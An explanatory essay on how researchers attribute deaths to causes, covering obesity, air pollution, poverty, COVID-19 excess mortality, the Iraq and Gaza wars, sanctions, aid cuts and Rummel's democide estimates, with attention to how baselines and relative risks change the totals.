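*Actual Causes of Death in the United States, 2000*, by Mokdad, Marks and colleagues (March 2004), attributed 400,000 US deaths a year to poor diet and physical inactivity, and 435,000 to tobacco. All four authors worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and they warned that diet and inactivity might soon overtake tobacco. The CDC publicised the comparison in *Physical Inactivity and Poor Nutrition Catching up to Tobacco* (2004).

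Most of the 400,000 deaths came from a calculation about body weight. The researchers took relative risks from six long-term studies and applied them to the weights of Americans in 1999 and 2000. Their baseline was a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) between 23 and 25. This gave an average of 494,921 deaths from being overweight or obese. Because extra weight can take years to kill, they averaged that figure with an estimate of 280,184 for 1991 and rounded the result to 385,000. They then added 15,000 deaths for other effects of diet and inactivity.

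They also added up their nine "actual causes" and reported that these explained 48.2 per cent of US deaths. The total counts some people twice. For example, the figures for alcohol and motor vehicles both include the roughly 16,700 people who died in alcohol-related crashes.

The CDC soon admitted an arithmetic mistake. Landers (2004), in *Calculating obesity's toll is more than a number*, reported that officials still believed the true figure was nearly as high as the original. The corrected abstract of *Actual causes of death in the United States, 2000* gives 365,000. According to California Healthline's *Experts React to CDC Admission That Study Overstated Number of Obesity-Related Deaths*, the agency's chief of science said that tobacco and obesity were still the two major risk factors for preventable death. An internal CDC inquiry found that one reason for the study's release was "acquiescence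 from dissenting scientists", according to California Healthline's *CDC Report Details Causes of Improper Release of Study on Obesity*.

A much larger revision followed in April 2005. *Excess Deaths Associated With Underweight, Overweight, and Obesity* (Flegal, Graubard and colleagues, 2005) attributed 111,909 deaths in 2000 to obesity, meaning a BMI of 30 or more (interval 53,754 to 170,064). People who were overweight but not obese, with a BMI from 25 to 30, had 86,094 fewer deaths than they would have had at normal-weight death rates. Counting both groups leaves 25,814 deaths (interval from well below zero to 137,913). The 385,000 also covered both groups, so the two studies differed by more than the headline figures of 400,000 and 112,000 suggest.

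The arithmetic mistake explains only 35,000 of the difference. The most important change was the source of the relative risks. Flegal and colleagues used three national surveys that had measured people's weight and then tracked their deaths. Using only the survey from the early 1970s would have given an estimate of 298,808 obesity deaths, compared with 26,917 using the late 1970s survey and 43,650 using the 1988 to 1994 survey. Combining all three gave an estimate 63 per cent lower than the oldest survey alone.

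The formula Mokdad and colleagues used also raised the estimate, because it is correct only for unadjusted relative risks and theirs were already adjusted for factors such as age and smoking. Using a suitable method on the same data lowered the result by more than 20 per cent. A narrower baseline raised the estimate too. Obesity accounted for 111,909 deaths when normal weight was defined as a BMI from 18.5 to 25, but 164,836 when it was defined as 23 to 25.

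Obesity estimates are this unstable because the relative risks are close to 1. Flegal and colleagues give the example of a country with 2 million deaths a year where 30 per cent of people are obese. A relative risk of 1.2 means 113,000 deaths from obesity, 1.4 means 214,000 and 1.6 means 305,000. An error of 0.2 in the relative risk can therefore change the total by about 100,000 deaths.

The lower relative risks in the newer surveys may be due to chance. They may also reflect better treatment of heart disease, in which case obesity had become less deadly. Rothman's model of component causes would predict this, since obesity kills fewer people when the other conditions needed for it to be fatal become rarer.

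Critics reasonably worry that low estimates like these make obesity look safer than it is. Illness makes people lose weight, and smokers tend to be both thinner and less healthy, so people of normal weight may die at a higher rate for reasons unrelated to their weight. Flegal tested this in *Supplemental Analyses for Estimates of Excess Deaths* by including only people in very good or excellent health who had never smoked, and by ignoring deaths in the first three years. The relative risk for being overweight stayed below 1, at 0.99 for people aged 70 or over and 0.45 for younger people.

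These tests weaken the objection but don't rule it out. A relative risk of 0.45 would mean that being overweight more than halves the risk of death. That is hard to believe, and the estimate probably reflects the small number of deaths left in that group. Some illnesses also cause weight loss more than three years before they kill. The 2005 method was clearly better than the one it replaced, but its exact total deserves little confidence. Twenty years later, the GBD's interval for high BMI still runs from 2.5 to 7.0 per cent of all DALYs.

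### The dispute over fossil-fuel air pollution

Estimates of annual deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution range from about 1 million to about 10 million. They mostly cover PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. Each combines a response curve, which gives the relative risk of death at each concentration of particles, with a source split, which gives the share of the pollution that comes from fossil fuels.

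The highest figure comes from Vohra, Vodonos and colleagues (2021), in *Global mortality from outdoor fine particle pollution generated by fossil fuel combustion*. They ran a model of the atmosphere for 2012 with and without fossil-fuel emissions, and attributed 10.2 million deaths to the difference. Allowing for cleaner air in China by 2018 lowered this to 8.7 million.

Vohra and colleagues used a steeper response curve than the 2015 GBD, which attributed 4.2 million deaths to outdoor PM2.5 from all sources. Few studies had covered very polluted cities at the time, so the GBD researchers filled the gap with data on smokers and people exposed to their smoke. Vohra and colleagues based their curve only on studies of air pollution, including newer ones from Asia. They also counted deaths from all causes among everyone over 14, while the GBD counted only deaths from five kinds of disease among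 people over 25. When they used another recent curve, the Global Exposure Mortality Model, with the same pollution levels, their total fell from 10.2 million to 6.7 million.

The interval around the 10.2 million runs from minus 47.1 million to 17.0 million. The lower end implausibly implies that fossil-fuel pollution prevented about as many deaths as the 47.5 million that occurred in that age group. It is so low because the curve has almost no data above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and most of the estimated deaths were in parts of Asia where the average concentration was higher than that. The central estimate depends on the same poorly known part of the curve, which is a good reason not to rely on that estimate either.

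At the other end of the range, *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* (McDuffie, Martin and colleagues, 2021) attributed 1.05 million deaths in 2017 to fossil fuels, out of 3.83 million from all outdoor PM2.5. The study used response curves from the 2019 GBD and the same atmospheric model as Vohra and colleagues. Both studies put average exposure at about 40 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, but Vohra and colleagues traced 71 per cent of those particles to fossil fuels, while McDuffie and colleagues traced only 27 per cent. McDuffie and colleagues attributed much of the rest to windblown dust and to wood and other solid biofuels. Vohra and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated other sources in northern India, where farmers burn crop residue.

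The way deaths are divided among pollution sources also explains most of the difference between two recent mid-range estimates of deaths from fossil fuels. The atmospheric scientist Jos Lelieveld, whose figures appear in *Climate change and human health in the urban environment*, attributes 8.3 million deaths a year to outdoor particles and ozone, and 5.1 million of them (about 61 per cent) to fossil fuels. *Environment and CVD* describes the 5.1 million as deaths that phasing out fossil fuels could avoid. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gives almost the same total, 8.4 million from particles alone, but attributes only 2.09 million (about 25 per cent) to fossil fuels.

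The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, also shows how much a new response curve alone can change an estimate. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 1.2 million fossil-fuel deaths for 2020. The next edition used the same atmospheric model with a newer curve and gave 2.09 million for 2021. When the researchers applied the new curve to earlier years as well, they found that deaths had fallen by 6.9 per cent since 2016, whereas comparing the two editions directly would show a rise of three quarters in a year.

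| Estimate | Year of pollution | Fossil-fuel deaths, millions | Deaths from all sources, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and colleagues, main curve | 2012 | 10.2 | Not given |
| Vohra and colleagues, alternative curve | 2012 | 6.7 | Not given |
| Lelieveld, including ozone | Annual | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Lancet Countdown, 2024 edition | 2021 | 2.09 | 8.4 |
| Lancet Countdown, 2023 edition | 2020 | 1.2 | Not given |
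| McDuffie and colleagues | 2017 | 1.05 | 3.83 |

A range of 1 to 5 million seems more defensible than any single figure. Better health studies could narrow the uncertainty about the response curve, but settling the source split will take better emissions records and better models of how particles form. Estimates of deaths per unit of energy, or from the electricity that data centres use, also depend on the choice of response curve and source split.

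### Poverty as a cause of death

In 2011, Galea and colleagues applied the same formula to social conditions, using US deaths in 2000. They attributed about 245,000 deaths to low education, 176,000 to racial segregation, 162,000 to a lack of social support, 133,000 to individual poverty, 119,000 to income inequality and 39,000 to living in a poor area (quoted in *Prevention Science and Health Equity*). If low education had been eligible for the CDC's list of actual causes, it would have ranked third, well above alcohol.

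The six figures add up to 874,000, more than a third of all US deaths that year, but they overlap heavily. People with little schooling are more likely to be poor, and poor people are more likely to live in segregated areas. *Associations Between Neighborhood-Level Racial Residential Segregation, Socioeconomic Factors, and Life Expectancy* compares 63,694 US neighbourhoods. Life expectancy averaged 75.1 years in the most segregated neighbourhoods and 79.3 in the least. Differences in education accounted for about 25 per cent of the link between segregation and life expectancy, and differences in poverty for about 34 per cent.

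The main objection to these figures is confounding. Poor people may die younger partly for reasons that money would not fix, and sometimes people are poor because they became ill and lost their jobs. *Social determinants and COVID-19 mortality*, a review of studies from several countries, found that some measures of poverty in US areas no longer had a statistically significant link to COVID-19 deaths once researchers adjusted for other features of those areas.

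Defenders of the figures can answer that adjustment often removes too much. If poverty leads people to smoke or live in crowded housing, smoking and crowding are part of how poverty kills them. Comparing only rich and poor people who smoke equally and live in similar homes would hide this part of the effect. Some links also remain after adjustment. In a study of 431,091 people in Navarre, Spain, included in the same review, those with incomes under €18,000 a year had about three times the odds of dying of COVID-19 (odds ratio 3.29, interval 2.16 to 5.03).

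Measuring poverty before the period in which deaths are counted helps with the problem of illness causing poverty. *Investigating associations between long-term poverty exposure and premature mortality* (Colvin, Swift and colleagues, 2025) used family incomes from 1985 to 2004 and deaths over the following 15 years. A final illness is unlikely to have caused poverty that long before death, although a lifelong disability could have.

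This makes it likely that poverty kills many people, but how many depends on the baseline, which is harder to define for poverty than for smoking. A world without poverty could be one where poor people receive cash, or one where they had more schooling and found better jobs, and these would probably prevent different numbers of deaths. Poverty is not among the GBD's 88 risk factors, so the deaths it causes appear under smoking, child growth failure, unsafe water and others.

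### What it would take to add AI

AI is not among the 88 risk factors either. To add it, researchers would first need an exposure they could measure. "AI" is too broad, as "chemicals" would be, so they would have to split it into exposures such as hours spent talking to a chatbot, miles driven by software and scans read by software. Each would need its own outcomes, such as suicide, road injuries or cancer deaths. Some deaths would already be counted under other risk factors. For example, any caused by pollution from data centres would come under particulate pollution.

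They would then need a relative risk for each pair of risk and outcome. For chatbots and suicide, this would mean comparing heavy users with similar people who rarely use them. Confounding would be severe, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more often. Obesity research has the same problem, because illness can cause low weight as well as result from it. A randomised trial would deal with the confounding, but it would have to be enormous because suicide is rare.

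The result would also be very sensitive to small errors in the relative risk. Suppose 20 per cent of adults are heavy users. Chatbots would account for about 1,960 of every 100,000 suicides if the relative risk were 1.1, but would prevent about 2,040 for every 100,000 that occurred if it were 0.9. Telling 1.1 from 0.9 is difficult even for common causes of death. Flegal and colleagues had data on 8,849 deaths, and for people aged 70 or over their interval for the relative risk of moderate obesity still ran from 0.91 to 1.17.

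Finally, researchers would need to choose a minimum-risk level of exposure, and zero may be the wrong choice. If software crashes less often than human drivers do, risk is lowest when software drives every mile, and human driving becomes the risk factor. The safest level could also be moderate use, just as the safest body weight lies between extremes. Researchers would also have to estimate relative risks from deaths that had already happened. They could eventually do this for chatbots or driving software, but not for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never occurred.

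## Counting excess deaths against a baseline

Excess deaths are the deaths from all causes in a period minus the number expected without some event, such as a pandemic or a war. The method doesn't require anyone to decide what each person died of, so it is useful in a crisis, when tests run short, hospitals close and doctors stop filling in death certificates. But researchers have to estimate the expected number, called the baseline, and any error in it makes the excess death count wrong by the same amount.

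### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a country recorded 100,000 deaths in 2015, and the annual number rose by 2,000 each year as its population aged, reaching 108,000 in 2019. An epidemic began in 2020, and 120,000 people died that year.

| Baseline for 2020 | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015 to 2019 | 104,000 | 16,000 |
| Average of 2017 to 2019 | 106,000 | 14,000 |
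| Same as 2019 | 108,000 | 12,000 |
| Straight line through 2015 to 2019 | 110,000 | 10,000 |

The straight line is the best choice here, because the population would have kept ageing without the epidemic. But trend lines are sensitive to unusual years. If a bad flu season had raised the 2015 total to 106,000, the five-year average would rise and the excess measured against it would fall to 14,800. The straight line would become flatter, and the excess measured against the line would rise to 12,400.

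Europe had a severe flu season in 2015, a year that many studies of COVID-19 included in their 2015 to 2019 reference period. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues, 2022) tested different baselines on 26 countries and regions. Age-standardised death rates had been falling, so in every one of them a simple average of past years set expected deaths too high and gave a lower excess than a trend line did. Adding a trend moved Lithuania from eleventh to first in the ranking by excess mortality. Using crude rates instead of age-standardised ones put Italy first, because its population is old.

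The choice of baseline years changes excess death estimates even in wealthy countries with good death registers. *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* compares 33 countries, using each of the 66 possible runs of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019 as a baseline. Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, as a percentage of expected deaths, were on average 4.6 percentage points lower across those baselines than with the 2017 to 2019 baseline alone.

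### COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021

Countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO for 2020 and 2021. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths (interval 13.23 to 16.58 million). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which leads the GBD, estimated 18.2 million in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022), compared with 5.94 million reported deaths in its data. Its interval, 17.1 to 19.6 million, doesn't overlap with the WHO's.

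Where death registers were good, the teams disagreed mainly about the baseline. The WHO team fitted a flexible curve, usually to deaths from 2015 to 2019. The IHME team averaged six models, weighting each by its predictive accuracy, as CODEm does.

The choice of baseline made a large difference in Germany. The WHO team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths, and IHME estimated 203,000. The WHO team had scaled up the German figures for 2016 to 2018 to correct for missing deaths, which made 2019 look like a dip. Their curve followed the dip downwards, which lowered the expected deaths and so raised the excess. When the team used the unadjusted figures and a straight line, their estimate fell to 122,000.

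For countries without usable registers, both teams predicted the excess from other information, such as reported COVID-19 deaths and rates of diabetes. The WHO team had monthly national data for only 100 countries. A paper on its methods, *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), criticises IHME for modelling the logarithm of the excess rate. Since a negative number has no logarithm, IHME's model could never predict that a country without data had fewer deaths than expected. The WHO team also considers IHME's intervals too narrow. These criticisms come from a rival team, but the one about logarithms is sound.

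India had the most excess deaths in both studies, but the WHO estimate for India was higher than IHME's (4.74 million compared with 4.07 million), so India doesn't explain the gap. IHME's estimates were higher for the United States (1.13 million compared with 932,000) and for Japan, where IHME found 111,000 excess deaths and the WHO team found fewer deaths than expected. *Comparative impact assessment of COVID-19 policy interventions in five South Asian countries* notes the criticism that IHME's figures for Japan and Italy imply an implausible fall in expected deaths.

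Later work makes a total of about 15 or 16 million look much more likely than 18 million. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, compared four sets of estimates for ten countries, found IHME's the highest in nine, and treated them as an outlier. IHME has also lowered its own total to 15.86 million. Its *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* gives 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, and Japan's excess is now negative. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* gives 10.4 million for 2021, almost the same as WHO's earlier estimate.

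Besides people killed by the virus, these totals include people who died because hospitals were full, and the WHO total also includes deaths from unrelated events such as the 2020 war in Armenia. The totals also subtract deaths that the pandemic prevented, for instance by reducing flu and traffic. Australia reported 2,250 COVID-19 deaths, but IHME estimated that 18,100 fewer people died there than expected. Excess deaths can therefore be zero even when the event itself killed thousands of people.

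Msemburi and colleagues argue that the virus directly caused most excess deaths in many countries, because places that kept infections low had few excess deaths. That pattern is good evidence that lockdowns alone didn't cause huge numbers of deaths in Australia or New Zealand, but weaker evidence for poor countries, where losing a vaccination programme or a few months' income could be more dangerous.

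### Violent and indirect deaths in Iraq

In a war, researchers can separate violent deaths from indirect ones, such as those from untreated illness or dirty water. Counting indirect deaths requires a baseline because some people would have died of illness anyway. Counting violent deaths barely requires one if the country was peaceful before the war, so large disagreements about them usually come from the sample.

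The best-known dispute of this kind is over deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. In 2006, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published a survey in *The Lancet* of 1,849 households in 47 clusters, or groups of neighbouring homes. They compared death rates before and after the invasion and estimated 655,000 excess deaths by July 2006, about 601,000 of them violent. The sample included about 12,800 of Iraq's roughly 26 million people, so each reported death represented about 2,000, and the estimate of violent deaths was based on about 300 reported deaths.

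The Iraq Family Health Survey, run by Iraqi ministries with help from the WHO, was much larger. *Iraq War mortality estimates*, a review of the early studies, describes a planned sample of 10,860 households in 1,086 clusters. The survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006 and published no total for indirect deaths. Interviewers couldn't safely reach 115 clusters, some of them in the most violent areas. The researchers estimated deaths in those clusters using data from Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies civilian deaths, mainly from news reports. Iraq Body Count's total for the period is about 50,000, which is best read as a minimum because many killings never reach the news.

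*The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll*, a commentary on the surveys, notes criticism of the 2006 study for its small sample and its use of clusters. Violence is concentrated, and one car bomb can kill people in several neighbouring homes, so the result of a cluster survey depends heavily on which streets the interviewers visit. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic details of the method.

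A later survey makes the 2006 survey's figure of 601,000 very hard to defend. Hagopian and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, interviewed about 2,000 households in 100 clusters. Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, used their data to estimate 200,000 violent deaths by June 2011 (interval 140,000 to 270,000), or 140,000 when counting only deaths backed by a certificate. Spagat has long criticized the 2006 survey, but even his higher estimate is a third of the 2006 figure and covers five more years.

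The indirect deaths are less certain. Hagopian and colleagues estimated about 405,000 excess deaths in total, with an interval from 48,000 to 751,000. Subtracting Spagat's estimate of violent deaths leaves roughly 200,000 to 265,000, but the interval is so wide that this isn't much more than a guess. The baseline also relied on families remembering deaths from as early as 2001. If they forgot enough deaths to lower the estimated pre-war death rate by 0.5 per 1,000 people a year, the excess would be overstated by more than 100,000.

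### The Gaza estimates

The Gaza Ministry of Health counts violent deaths using hospital records and reports from families, among other sources. According to Gulf Times' *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says*, the United Nations accepts the ministry's figures and Israel disputes them. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* says recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

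Capture-recapture estimates the deaths that official lists miss by comparing overlapping lists of the dead. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names are on both. The first list includes 60 per cent of the people on the second, so if it includes the same share of all the dead, about 1,000 people died. If being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other, the true number is higher. A January 2025 study in *The Lancet* applied this method to the first nine months of the Gaza war and found that the official tally had probably missed around 40 per cent of direct deaths, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Humanitarian Health's *Gaza war death toll could be 40% higher, says study*.

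*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer peer-reviewed estimate, based on a survey of 2,000 households with 9,729 people. Ayyub (2026) reported that a Palestinian polling centre did the fieldwork; its head, Khalil Shikaki, co-wrote the study. The survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths between October 7, 2023 and January 5, 2025. The ministry's count for the period was 49,090, or 34.7 per cent lower.

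The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. Prewar projections implied that about 7,760 of those would have happened anyway, leaving an excess of 8,540 (interval 4,540 to 12,500). Adding the violent deaths gives a total of about 83,700. The survey didn't count another 12,200 missing people as dead.

Surveys like this can miss families with no survivors left to interview, which would make the total too low. Mass displacement also makes it harder to draw a representative sample. Families usually don't know how an army chose its targets, so their answers can't show how many deaths involved AI-assisted targeting.

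A much-quoted letter in *The Lancet* in July 2024 assumed four indirect deaths for every direct one and suggested that the war could eventually cause up to 186,000 deaths. The survey found about one excess non-violent death for every nine violent ones. This doesn't refute the letter, which included deaths that had yet to happen, but it shows that borrowing a ratio from other wars is risky.

### Deaths attributed to economic sanctions

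Any deaths from economic sanctions are indirect, so they have to be estimated by comparison. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) used death rates from 152 countries between 1971 and 2022. Broadly, studies of this kind estimate how death rates under sanctions differ from what they would otherwise have been, then multiply the difference by the number of people affected. For unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the United Nations, the estimate was 564,258 deaths a year. According to *New study estimates over half a million people die each year*, a press release from the authors' institute, CEPR, most of the dead since 1970 were children under five.

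Estimates of deaths from sanctions can be confounded, because a coup or civil war can both bring on sanctions and raise the death rate. The researchers used methods meant to separate cause from correlation, but those methods rely on assumptions about how the country would have fared without sanctions. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of earlier research, found that many studies did little to trace how sanctions caused harm and that effects differed from one episode to another. A worldwide average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular set of sanctions.

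CEPR also says that sanctions kill about as many people as wars do, including civilians. If the total for war includes only people killed by violence, this comparison makes sanctions look worse relative to war than they are. A fair comparison would also count indirect deaths from war, which Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate for 193 countries in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, after removing battle deaths.

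### Projected deaths from aid cuts

The figure of 14 million deaths from US aid cuts is a projection, mostly of deaths that haven't happened yet. In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) first analysed past data on 133 countries and territories. High funding per person from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was associated with a 15 per cent reduction in deaths at all ages and a 32 per cent reduction among young children. They then projected deaths up to 2030 with and without the cuts. The projection with cuts had 14,051,750 more deaths, including about 4.5 million among children under five.

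Cavalcanti and colleagues give an interval from 8.5 to 19.7 million, so most of the digits in the headline figure are meaningless. Even this interval may be too narrow, because much depends on what other governments do. UCLA, where one of the authors works, calls the projection the most probable scenario but says outcomes could vary with how governments and institutions respond. Confounding is a problem here too, because countries that received a lot of aid may have improved for other reasons, such as better government.

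A follow-up in February 2026 looked at aid from all donors. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports that it projected 9.4 million deaths if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. The 9.4 million is lower than the 14 million projected for cuts by the United States alone, but the two figures rest on different scenarios. According to *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, the 9.4 million assumes that aid shrinks by 11 per cent a year in 93 countries, while the 14 million assumes a near-complete end to USAID programmes in 133. The follow-up's lead author also worked on the first study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

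When researchers study a past event in a place with good death registers, they know how many people died and have to estimate only how many would have died otherwise. When they project future deaths, they have to estimate both numbers. By 2031 we should know roughly how many people died in these countries, and we could then check whether the projected total was close. We still won't be able to observe how many would have died if the aid had continued.

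### Who is responsible for an excess?

Comparing deaths with a baseline can show how many more people died than expected, but attributing those deaths to an actor takes a separate argument. An excess after the invasion of Iraq includes people killed by US troops, insurgents and militias, along with people who couldn't reach a hospital. Hagopian and colleagues asked families who was responsible for each violent death, and the families named someone in about four cases out of five. A war's opponents might attribute the whole excess to the government that invaded, because none of it would have happened otherwise. That is a reasonable use of the but-for test, but by the same test, the insurgents who planted bombs also caused the deaths from those bombs.

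Headlines often leave out this argument. i-Base's *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* attributes to the United States a total that came from the severe scenario for all donors. Both policy studies have also been presented with judgments that their numbers alone can't support. CEPR calls sanctions immoral, and CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide* quotes Cavalcanti and colleagues blaming "a conscious and avoidable policy choice". These judgments may be right, but a sanctioned government that spends its remaining money on weapons also made a choice, as did other donors who could have replaced the aid.

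The choice of baseline can carry a moral assumption. Ending USAID results in millions of additional deaths when compared with a world where aid continues. If the baseline is instead a world where the aid never existed, the programmes saved about 3.3 million lives a year, by one estimate, and ending them only stops that benefit. Whether a donor who stops giving has killed anyone depends on what it was obliged to give, and the same question arises for governments that let people starve in famines.

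## Attributing deaths to governments: the democide estimates

The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments, because he thought "genocide" left out too many victims. His total for the twentieth century, which he eventually raised from 169 million to 262 million, is probably the best-known attempt to attribute deaths to governments. It includes camp prisoners whose deaths a cause-of-death coder would list under infection or malnutrition.

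### Murder as the model

In *Definition of Democide*, Rummel borrows his attribution rule from criminal law, under which a person commits murder by killing on purpose or by causing a death through reckless disregard for life, such as when a mother neglects her baby until it starves. Rummel holds governments to the same standard, so democide includes massacres, deaths by torture, executions without a proper trial and killings to fill a quota. It also includes deaths from forced labour, deportations, and famines in which officials withhold aid or knowingly make the hunger worse. The Soviet government presumably didn't want prisoners to die on the way to its labour camps, since it lost useful workers when they did. Rummel still counts those deaths because the government knew the conditions were deadly.

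For wartime deaths, Rummel follows the Geneva Conventions. He excludes soldiers killed in combat and civilians who die in crossfire or in the bombing of a munitions factory. He counts deaths from the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as democide, because the attackers made no distinction between military targets and the city around them. He also excludes rioters killed with weapons in their hands and people executed for crimes such as murder or treason, unless the government invented the charge.

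"Government" here includes rebels and warlords who rule territory they have conquered, and death squads that officials tolerate. Rummel's rule also depends on what rulers knew. If two famines followed from the same policy and killed the same number of people, but only one ruler knew that people were starving, only that ruler's famine would be democide. Both rulers caused the deaths under the but-for test, but Rummel's rule adds a test of blame, so new evidence about a dictator's state of mind can move millions of deaths into the category.

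### Summing the lows and the highs

*Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) drew on almost 8,200 published estimates of mass killing, war deaths and related matters, from over a thousand sources. Rummel looked for the lowest and highest figures, including those from a regime's apologists and its enemies. For each kind of killing by a regime, he reduced the estimates to a low, a middle and a high figure, then added up the lows, middles and highs separately.

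Suppose estimates of a regime's executions run from 10,000 to 40,000, and estimates of deaths in its camps run from 50,000 to 300,000. Adding these gives a total of 60,000 to 340,000. If Rummel judged 20,000 executions and 120,000 camp deaths most likely, his middle total would be 140,000. He chose such figures by reading about the events and giving weight to specialists, and he calls the result a subjective probability.

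The range is meant to bracket the truth, and it is often very wide. For Communist China from 1949 to 1987, it runs from 6.0 million to 102.7 million, with a middle figure of 35,236,000. Rummel kept the last digits, which are meaningless, so that readers could match the totals to his tables of calculations. He warns that all his figures are "fundamentally nothing short of wrong" and writes that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 per cent of them. Even for the Holocaust, with the Nazi archives open, the best estimates of the number of Jews killed differed by 41 per cent.

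Adding up the low estimates and the high estimates separately is a cautious way to deal with random errors, which should partly cancel out, but it gives less protection against errors in the same direction. If nearly everyone who wrote about a closed country had fled it, or nearly everyone worked for its government, the true death toll could be below the lowest published figure or above the highest.

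### What the 1994 total contained

The 1994 book gives a total of 169.2 million for 1900 to 1987. Four regimes account for about three quarters of it: the Soviet Union (61.9 million), Communist China (35.2 million), Nazi Germany (20.9 million) and Nationalist China (about 10 million). The order is very different when deaths are measured as a share of population. The Khmer Rouge killed about 2 million people, roughly 8 per cent of Cambodia's population a year, compared with 0.42 per cent a year in the Soviet Union.

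Rummel had started the research to test whether democracies kill less than other governments. He sorted the deaths by type of regime and set them beside deaths in battle:

| Type of regime | Democide, millions | Battle dead, millions | Democide per year, % of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.01 |
| Authoritarian | 28.7 | 15.3 | 0.21 |
| Totalitarian | 138.0 | 14.4 | 0.40 |
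| Groups with no identified regime | 0.5 | – | – |
| Total | 169.2 | 34.0 | |

He concluded from this that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely", which he called the Power Principle. His ranges support this as well as his middle figures do, since his low total for authoritarian regimes is above his high total for democracies, and his low total for totalitarian regimes is above his high total for authoritarian ones.

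The table, though, attributes democide to the regime that did the killing and battle deaths to the regime whose side suffered them. A Soviet soldier shot by a German, for example, counts as a Soviet battle death. The table is good evidence about which kinds of regime murder, but its war column shows which kinds lose people in wars, not which kinds start them.

More than nine tenths of the victims of democide by democracies were foreigners, mainly civilians in bombed German and Japanese cities. Rummel says this fits his principle because officials planned the killing in secret, under censorship and with unchecked wartime powers. His explanation has some merit, but if secret killing by an elected government counts as a lapse from democracy, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the principle.

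### From 174 million to 262 million

A later total, extended to 1999, was 174 million. In late 2005 Rummel raised it twice within two weeks, announcing each change by email to a list he put at 21,000 addresses. The blog Marginal Revolution (2005) quoted the first email, and *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (Rummel, 2005) contains both.

Rummel's first change was to add 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. He had always held Mao Zedong's policies responsible for the famine, but he hadn't counted it as democide because he thought Mao had been misled. In that account, local managers exaggerated their harvests for fear of punishment, leaders exported grain they believed was surplus, and the government changed course once investigators found people starving. *Mao: the Unknown Story*, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, persuaded him that Mao had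 known from the beginning and didn't care, so he reclassified the famine as intentional.

He had previously estimated the famine's toll at 27 million, but accepted Chang and Halliday's figure of 38 million based on their sources. So 27 million of the increase came from reclassifying deaths he already recognised, and 11 million from adopting the higher estimate.

That second step also determined which country ranked first. In the 1994 figures, the Soviet Union was far ahead of Communist China. Adding 27 million famine deaths raises China's total from 1949 onward to 62.2 million, about level with the Soviet Union's 61.9 million. Adding 38 million raises it to 73.2 million, or 76.7 million if killings by Mao's forces before 1949 are included. Rummel concluded that Mao had surpassed Stalin.

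The second change was to the estimate of deaths under colonial rule. Rummel had previously found published estimates adding up to only 870,000 deaths in European colonies. After studying the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession, he attributed 10 million deaths to it, in line with other writers. He then reasoned that forced labour must have killed people throughout colonial Africa and Asia, as it had in the Soviet camps, and added 50 million deaths to the colonial total, including the 10 million in the Congo.

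Rummel changed his estimate of how many people forced labour had killed, but his definition had always included forced labour, so this wasn't really a reclassification. His evidence for the colonies outside the Congo is thin. *Statistics Of Pre-20th Century Democide* shows how he sometimes filled such gaps for earlier centuries. He set a minimum of 10 million deaths for colonial forced labour, then checked its plausibility by calculating that it meant about 4,700 deaths a year for each of seven colonial powers. That is a reasonable way to see whether a guess is absurd, but the figure is still a guess. Leopold's rule over the Congo also began in 1885, so if the estimate of 10 million deaths there covers all of his rule, many of those people died before the 20th century, the period Rummel was counting.

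Rummel's summary page, *20th Century Democide*, gives a final total of 262 million deaths, after adding 38 million and 50 million to the earlier 174 million. Only 27 million of the 88 million added can be called pure reclassification, and the other 61 million depends on new estimates.

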